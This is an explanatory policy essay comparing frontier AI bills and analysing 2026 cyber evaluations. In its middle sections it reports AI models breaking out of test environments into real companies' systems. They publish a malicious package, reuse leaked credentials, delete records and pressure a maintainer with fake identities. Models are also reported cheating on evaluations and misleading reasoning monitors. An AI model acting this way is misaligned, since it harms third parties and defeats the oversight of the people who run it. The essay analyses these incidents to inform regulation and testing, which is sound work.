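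Real attacks take many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could be about 26 to 88 per cent for a model that succeeded six times and about 7 to 65 per cent for one that succeeded three times.

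In a long attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing the whole attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 98.4 per cent chance of success at each one to complete the range six times in ten. With a 96.3 per cent chance, it would complete the range three times in ten, and with a 90 per cent chance, about once in 30 attempts.

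AISI built these two ranges around weaknesses that its experts planted. Its hardest range has no planted flaw, and two models have now solved it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December 2026. The agency argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk for every organisation.

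Testers can also give a model real software and see whether it finds flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI tried this with GPT-6 Astra on a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. Experts watched but did not give the model any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the official release's protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system, and within 12 hours it used one to gain control that an ordinary user should not have.

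Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for OpenAI and Anthropic, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. OpenAI nevertheless judged that Astra met its Critical threshold for attacks on hardened systems. The two findings are compatible only if a system can count as hardened without having all its defences in place, and the threshold does not specify how much protection is required.

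A model can also score highly by recalling flaws from its training data or by cheating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of those flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. AISI reports on its *Blog* that it has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model solved a task as well as whether it did.

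### From a flaw to $500 million of damage

An attacker, human or machine, has to turn a software flaw into a working attack, find a victim that uses the software, reach the equipment that matters and disable it for long enough to cause heavy losses. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower cover only the middle of this process, starting after the attacker has entered the network. AISI also notes that its ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

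Suppose a defender had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. An attacker who took all 32 steps would go unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time. A model that completes the range 60 per cent of the time without defenders would then succeed undetected about 12 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows how a small chance of detection at every step can catch most long attacks.

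How far an attack spreads also affects the damage. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, cost more than $10 billion by the White House's estimate. It spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Many companies had not installed the fix, so the attack did far more damage than one using a newly discovered flaw in a rarely used program could have.

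OpenAI has three scenarios for a catastrophic attack with Astra: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, the company assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. This is close to SB 1047's comparison with a world without the model.

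Defenders need to act quickly because a software fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install a fix each week. If attackers need four weeks to build a working attack, about 6 per cent of the organisations are still exposed when it is ready. If a model cuts the work to one day, about 91 per cent are still exposed, nearly fifteen times as many for the same flaw. To bring the share back to 6 per cent, defenders would have to halve the number of exposed organisations every six hours, which is why the NCSC now advises them to install fixes within hours.

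Models help defenders too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in 2026. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, but a utility that lets software change its systems automatically risks shutting them down by mistake.

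### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attacks that officials reported in late 2026 were less sophisticated than these test results might suggest. On 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacking largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Some attacks took services offline, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity by people or AI agents (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

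Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to the surge in newly discovered flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers were mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. The attacks would then have relied little on finding unknown flaws, the ability that makes the strongest models most impressive in tests.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November by Britain's NCSC, had forecast AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. An attack can target infrastructure without disabling it, and one that interrupts a service for an afternoon will usually cost far less than $500 million.

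It is debatable whether such attacks would have been "significantly more difficult" without the models, as SB 1047's June text required. According to the NCSC, the AI agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability, which suggests the same attacks were possible before. But the agents made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and a court that counted time and money as difficulty could find a significant effect. The June text would still not have applied to a cheap open model below its compute threshold.

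If an agent breaks into a company by itself and a criminal then takes over to demand a ransom, only part of the conduct had human supervision. SB 53's clause on human supervision seems to be written for attacks that are supervised either throughout or not at all.

### A test measured in money

Most tests report the share of tasks a model completes, which is hard to compare with a limit in dollars. A study that Anthropic published in December 2025 instead measured simulated theft in dollars. It used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. The researchers collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, then had AI agents attack copies of them.

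Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. This is more than SB 1047's limit of $500 million, but it combines 207 separate thefts, and the models' training data may have described many of the original thefts. On contracts that thieves first exploited after the models' training data ended, the best models took $4.6 million, less than 1 per cent of the bill's limit.

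The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, so the simulated attacks were barely profitable. Current models are much more capable, so the result is best read as a demonstration of the method.

The dollar figure depends heavily on how much money a contract holds. The same skill might yield $3,000 from one contract and $300 million from another, and a rise in the price of digital currencies would make an unchanged model look more dangerous. The figure also leaves out the later steps of moving and selling the stolen currency, which an exchange may freeze.

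Smart contracts are also unusually easy for software to steal from. Anyone can read the code of many contracts, a theft can take seconds, and the thief may not need to deceive anyone. Success with them is therefore weak evidence that a model could steal from a bank. But cryptocurrency thefts can exceed SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in one theft. They deceived the people who approved a transfer, and the smart contract test does not measure that ability.

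Anthropic's researchers told the agents to take the money, so their study measures whether a model could steal and provides no evidence on whether it would steal when its user had asked for something else.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence on that second question. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's case involved three companies. Martin notes that the models got in by basic means in most of the summer's cases.

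OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Its instructions also did not limit where it could look.

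Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages for this kind of threat. One company exposed login details during its examination, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Earlier in the run, the model had tried and failed to obtain money to pay for a phone number.

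Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of a test. It did so in four runs, downloading user data, deleting records and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in the same depth.

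AISI had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

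### Which parts of the definitions the incidents met

The Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic reported meets most of the definitions except for the size of the harm.

| Element | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a person | "Autonomously": met | "Limited human oversight": met | "No meaningful human oversight": probably met |
| Kind of conduct | A Penal Code violation if a human had the necessary mental state: probably met | A crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence: arguable | A cyberattack: met, in the ordinary sense of the word |
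| Kind of result | Bodily harm, theft or harm to property: arguable, since the model took login details | Death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss: arguable | Death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property: arguable |
| Size of the harm | $500 million: not met | Mass casualties or $500 million: not met | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion: not met |

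The 15 systems would have had to suffer more than $33 million of damage each to reach SB 1047's limit. The models harmed no one physically, and Anthropic reports nothing that suggests losses on that scale.

The models might still meet the definitions, because both laws concern harm that could happen. The package reached few victims partly because the repository's security systems removed it quickly and the only systems that installed it were scanning for threats. If a model did the same thing with a package that thousands of companies used, the losses might be much larger. The incident shows that Mythos 5 would take such an action in at least one situation, but not how often it would do so or how much damage would follow.

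The incidents may not have met SB 53's lower standard for reporting either. Nobody was hurt, so none of them qualified as a loss of control. The Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic found that its models did not try to hide what they had done. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived members of the public, but the Act refers to deception of the developer.

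The final text of California's SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no injury occurred. A developer could still have argued that a small break-in did not demonstrably increase the risk of one causing $500 million in damage.

### Theft without a thief's intention

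Most serious crimes, including murder, extortion and theft, require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. A person who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake, for example, is not a thief, because theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of it. Legislators writing about autonomous crime therefore had to decide how to apply this requirement to a model, since nobody can directly observe its intentions, if it has any.

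Before June 2024, the test in SB 1047 was whether the conduct would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. The June amendment changed this to a human "with the necessary mental state". A court would decide whether a person who did what the model did, with that mental state, would have committed a crime, so nobody would have to prove anything about the model's mind.

Read literally, this wording covers honest mistakes. In 2020 Citibank accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. This was not theft, but it would have been if an employee had arranged the transfer to steal the money. If a model made the same mistake, the June text would treat the error as if the model had intended to steal, and the amount is well over $500 million. A court could avoid this result by counting only conduct that looks deliberate, but it would then have to ask again what the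 model was trying to do.

The final text requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which excludes minor offences that need no guilty mind. But it leaves unclear whether the imagined human is assumed to have the required state of mind. SB 53 doesn't mention mental states. This matters less for cyberattacks, because the Act covers them whether or not they would be crimes if a human committed them. For theft, a developer could argue that if a model took money because it misunderstood its instructions, a human who made the same mistake would not have committed theft.

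That argument resembles one possible defence of Mythos 5. A human security tester who had been assured that every system within reach was part of an exercise would probably not be guilty of knowingly breaking into someone else's system. In July Anthropic accepted roughly this explanation because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew the claim, saying that it should not have relied on the model's statements about its own beliefs.

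In one of several tests of this explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model could interpret the evidence correctly but usually did not while pursuing its task.

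The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, changing the evidence it had seen. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, much as before. When the researchers added an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route.

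These experiments are more informative than asking a model about its intentions, because they show which facts its conduct depends on. If a model stops stealing when it learns that the money is real, it plausibly stole because it believed otherwise, but if it carries on, that belief made no difference. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission. A court might accept such results in place of evidence of intention, although SB 53 does not direct it to.

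They also come closer to showing recklessness than intent. In law, a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Anthropic interrupted copies of the run shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. In up to 88 per cent of its answers, the model acknowledged that they might. That share had fallen almost to zero by the time it published the package. A jury could find a human reckless on similar evidence, though the model gave those answers only because the researchers asked. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as private.

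Testing what a model will do is harder than testing what it can do, because its behaviour varies more with the situation than its capabilities do. OpenAI built simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of them and Astra in none. But in September AISI found, using different simulations, that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, but estimating how often a model will misbehave requires simulations that resemble its actual use.

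Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell whether they would have done the same to a real company.

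### When human oversight is meaningful

SB 53 also leaves "meaningful" undefined. A person who reads and approves every step is clearly supervising the model, unlike one who starts it and leaves it unattended. Most AI agents work somewhere in between, with users who set a goal, look in occasionally and check the result.

Supervision was loose in the 2026 tests. Anthropic kept full records, but nobody intervened while the models worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run, and the company did not find the January incident until August. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI's models could count as supervised, because the monitoring eventually worked, or as unsupervised for nearly all of the time the unsanctioned activity lasted.

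OpenAI's expert tests of Astra show that "oversight" is also ambiguous. The experts watched the model for safety reasons and could presumably have stopped it, but the rules of the test prevented them from directing its work. Astra was under oversight if the term means the power to stop a model, but not if it means deciding what the model does next. SB 53 lists oversight, intervention and supervision as alternatives, which suggests that the power to stop a model might be enough.

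Requiring a person to approve each action would not solve the problem. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in the run in which it published the package. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need nearly 16 hours, and would have to recognise the few that were dangerous. A reviewer who approved them in large batches would nominally be overseeing the model but would probably miss the dangerous ones.

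Companies increasingly use other AI models to do this checking and alert a person when necessary. Whether that counts as human oversight presumably depends on how often the alerts come in time. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

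A tester could measure oversight by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous actions into an agent's work and counting how many the supervisor stops before they take effect. The oversight is clearly meaningful if the supervisor stops nine in ten, and clearly not if the supervisor stops none. But the result would apply only to one company's way of using the model. A developer assessing a model before release would still have to predict how closely customers will supervise it, and people tend to check a system less carefully the longer it works without an obvious mistake.

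## What a finding of danger requires, and who checks it

SB 53 and the final text of SB 1047 describe dangerous capabilities in similar terms, but they impose very different duties on a developer that finds one. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could give decisive help with a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the developer could not have released the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under SB 53, it may release the model the same day if its own published framework allows this and it publishes a summary of what it found.

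### From a ban on release to a duty to publish

SB 1047 provided three ways to enforce its ban. A senior officer had to certify the developer's compliance to the state every year, and from 2026 an outside auditor had to examine it annually. The Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

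SB 53 has no ban. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

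Because the framework is binding, a company that promises not to release a model above a certain threshold would break the law by releasing one. But it may change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model exceeded the threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and release the model.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendment removed this ban along with the rest of that text, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule. Illinois also relies on published frameworks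 and has no general ban on release, but adds the yearly independent audit from 2028.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California has not announced any enforcement action under SB 53.

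The dispute was over the meaning of a promise that OpenAI itself had written. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but in cases about penalties they often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies to a framework. If courts favor the defendant, a vague threshold protects the company that wrote it.

### What an auditor can check

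An auditor could check whether the developer followed its own plan, whether the plan was good enough, or whether the model lacks the dangerous ability. Suppose the plan requires a biology quiz before release and treats any score below 90 per cent as safe. The model scores 85 per cent, and the developer releases it.

An auditor who checks only compliance will approve this release. One who also judges the plan may object that a quiz leaves out practical work, or that the company never tested the model with its refusals removed. Finding out whether the model has the ability requires testing it again, with better methods if possible. Each check costs more than the one before and needs different skills. An accountant could do much of the compliance audit, but only specialists in biology and in AI testing could retest the model.

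SB 1047's audit covered compliance with the bill's own requirements, including the duty to take reasonable care, so the auditor would have had to form some view of whether the developer's plan was good enough. SB 53 and the amended New York law require no outside audit. Developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. The Illinois audit covers whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

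Compliance audits can still reveal that a company skipped a test or changed a threshold without announcing it, which outsiders have no other reliable way to learn. They also make it riskier for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it. But they add to the incentive to promise little, because an auditor can only find a company in breach of commitments it has made.

### The FRONTIER Act's two layers of review

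The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, separates the question of whether a developer follows its own framework from whether that framework is adequate. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor could have no financial interest in the company, and the company could not make payment depend on the result. A redacted copy of the report would have to be published within 30 days.

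The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were adequate, and would report at least every six months. To get a licence, it would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and the department would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

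For the verifier, "adequate" means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's test is indifferent to extreme outcomes, and a model can also pass it without a safeguard that costs much less than the harm it would prevent. American courts often treat omitting such a precaution as negligent. The invented model discussed earlier has benefits of $50 billion a year and an expected annual loss of $10 billion. If a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that loss, the test still would not require it, because the benefits already exceed the risk.

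The test also requires a verifier to estimate how much good a model will do. An organisation staffed by virologists and security engineers has no special skill at this and would probably have to start from the developer's own forecasts. Still, because no safeguard reduces risk to zero, a standard that ignored benefits could prohibit a model that sped up vaccine development just because it also gave attackers a little help.

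A verifier that finds a problem must recommend corrective action. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to reply. It has no equivalent penalty for replying that it will do nothing, although the Commerce Department could require corrective action through regulations.

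Supporters of private verification argue that the government cannot write technical rules fast enough. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which backed the bill, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. The July text would make verifiers accountable mainly through their licences, which they could lose if a model they had approved proved insufficiently safe. It would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

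That market would have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a similar scheme, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If the five laboratories were customers of equal size, a verifier that lost one would lose a fifth of the market. Developers would choose their own verifiers, so a strict one might struggle to find work. But verifiers could also lose their licences, which gives them a reason to recommend more precautions than they think necessary.

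Under the July text, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions, yet would require its holder to issue all the required regulations within 180 days.

### When the government could stop a model

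Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release with an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A bad report from a verifier would not by itself stop a release. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

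The word "imminent" may restrict this power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. A model could therefore pose an imminent catastrophic risk today even if nobody expected an attack for years. A court might apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the definition gives the government a good argument for a broader one.

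Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an emergency order would extend to fine-tuned versions of the model. It would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, as in distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, so the power is much stronger against a closed model than an open-weight one.

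### Approval before release and government testers

In November, Representative Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, Targeted News Service reported. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It no longer overrides stronger state laws.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so delay or uncertainty would hold up the release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the opposite default, since a developer could release a model unless the government found a danger in time. SB 1047's original exemption similarly put the burden on developers, but a developer without an exemption could still release a model under safeguards.

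CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, before American legislators settled on published safety frameworks instead. The main practical difficulty with licensing is the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that such a requirement is only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency enforcing it. A regulator that cannot keep up with new models must either delay harmless ones or approve models it has barely examined.

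The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to having an outsider check what the model can do. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

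The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic would probably have had to pay for any loss to the company whose live database Claude Mythos 5 entered, even if Anthropic had not been careless. Such liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

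Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but they object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time, at the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, so the government could stop a model long before it had a regular system for testing models.

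The table compares what follows from a finding of danger with what an outsider has to check.

| Law or bill | Consequence of finding the model dangerous | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | No release while the risk is unreasonable | Compliance with the bill, including its duty of reasonable care |
| SB 53 and New York, as amended | Whatever the developer's framework provides | None |
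| Illinois | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Whether the developer followed its plan, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Corrective advice; an emergency order if the risk is imminent | Whether the developer followed its plan; for the largest developers, also whether the plan is adequate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government can block the model | Assessment by independent verification organisations |
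| MONITOR Act | No approval, so no release | Assessment by independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government can block the model | Government tests of the model itself |

None of these texts requires proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even government evaluators would decide whether a model met a safety standard, which a capable model might do if its safeguards were good enough. This is sensible because negative test results are weak evidence, but it means the safeguards need checking as carefully as the model.

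### Reviews and audits without a statute

The federal government already reviews some models before release. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

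The order told several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to set up a classified process by 1 August for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and deciding whether it is a "covered frontier model" (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). It does not use training compute to decide which models count. This is close to SB 1047's original idea of sorting models by what they can do, although the order deals only with hacking. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to train for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

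Representatives Obernolte and Trahan described participation as voluntary in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress sees this as the start of government approval for public releases.

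An informal system of this kind can act quickly, and it did not have to wait for Congress. But a developer that disagrees gets no hearing and has no published standard to cite, and the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to put the finding in writing before issuing a final order, show the company the evidence, and defend the decision in court if challenged. The same text would make emergency orders the executive branch's only enforceable way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

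Companies have also accepted outside audits without a statute. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start before then will have to rely on each company's own rules or their own judgement.

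In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told senators that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. A company can leave a voluntary accord when an audit becomes inconvenient, though leaving publicly would be embarrassing.

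### Whether the law should address ability or use

The main objection to all these schemes is that the law should regulate what people do with AI, not what a model could do. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He criticised the bill's reliance on size and cost, and also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He thought it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

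This argument has a lot in its favour. The same model can write a school timetable or help to plan an attack, so its abilities alone are weak evidence of whether a particular use is harmful. Regulators of medicine and banking already understand the dangers in their own fields. A rule about use also covers small models and harms that no list of catastrophes includes, such as a program that wrongly denies people medical care. Duties on the developer, by contrast, raise the cost of every use, including harmless ones.

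Rules about use work best when the user is easy to identify, has something to lose and causes harm that money can repair. A hospital meets all three conditions. Someone planning a biological attack may meet none of them, and has already decided to break a much more serious law than any AI regulation. Suing afterwards recovers little if the attacker has $50,000 and the damage is $2 billion, and money cannot undo deaths. The developer may be the only party that can act before an attack, and if it publishes the model's weights, it can act only before release.

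In several of the 2026 incidents, no customer was using the model, so a law limited to hospitals, banks and other high-risk settings would not have applied. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both cover models that a company uses only internally.

But this reply justifies regulating abilities only where the harm would be very large or irreversible. It is also weaker for closed models, because their developers can withdraw access when they see misuse. For discrimination in lending or bad medical advice, rules about use are usually better, and a state can have both kinds of law.

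Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is an objection to measuring danger by compute. The classified benchmark shows one way to select models by ability instead. Regulators could not run an expensive test on every small model, so they would still need a cheap way to decide which ones to test. Training compute could be part of that decision, along with a quick test that weak models fail.

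### Disclosure as a first step

Some people who accept the case for regulating abilities still think it is too early to ban or license models. Ziosi and colleagues value SB 53 for the evidence it can give later legislators, but they don't regard it as a final answer. They say California will need better evaluation and more complete reporting of serious incidents. A mistaken disclosure rule is also easier to correct than a mistaken ban.

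The approach depends on requiring developers to disclose the right things. The most useful evidence of 2026 came from the break-ins during tests, which SB 53 may not have required developers to report. Companies voluntarily published much of what is known about these break-ins. Legislators who want disclosure to guide later laws should therefore set the reporting threshold far below the threshold for catastrophe, because a break-in that costs $10,000 can be informative even though that is far less than $1 billion.

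The state laws do not specify what result would justify a stricter duty, so each new finding restarts the political argument. A legislature could set the threshold in advance, for example by requiring approval before release once an independent trial showed that a model doubled beginners' success at a harmless substitute for weapons work. Developers would then know what to expect, though some might avoid paying for a trial that could bring new duties.

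Federal law could also interrupt the process. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers, and the ban has no expiry date. The draft from which it came, the Great American AI Act, limited its ban to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. Preventing states from acting on what they learn from disclosure makes little sense if its purpose is to learn which rules are needed.
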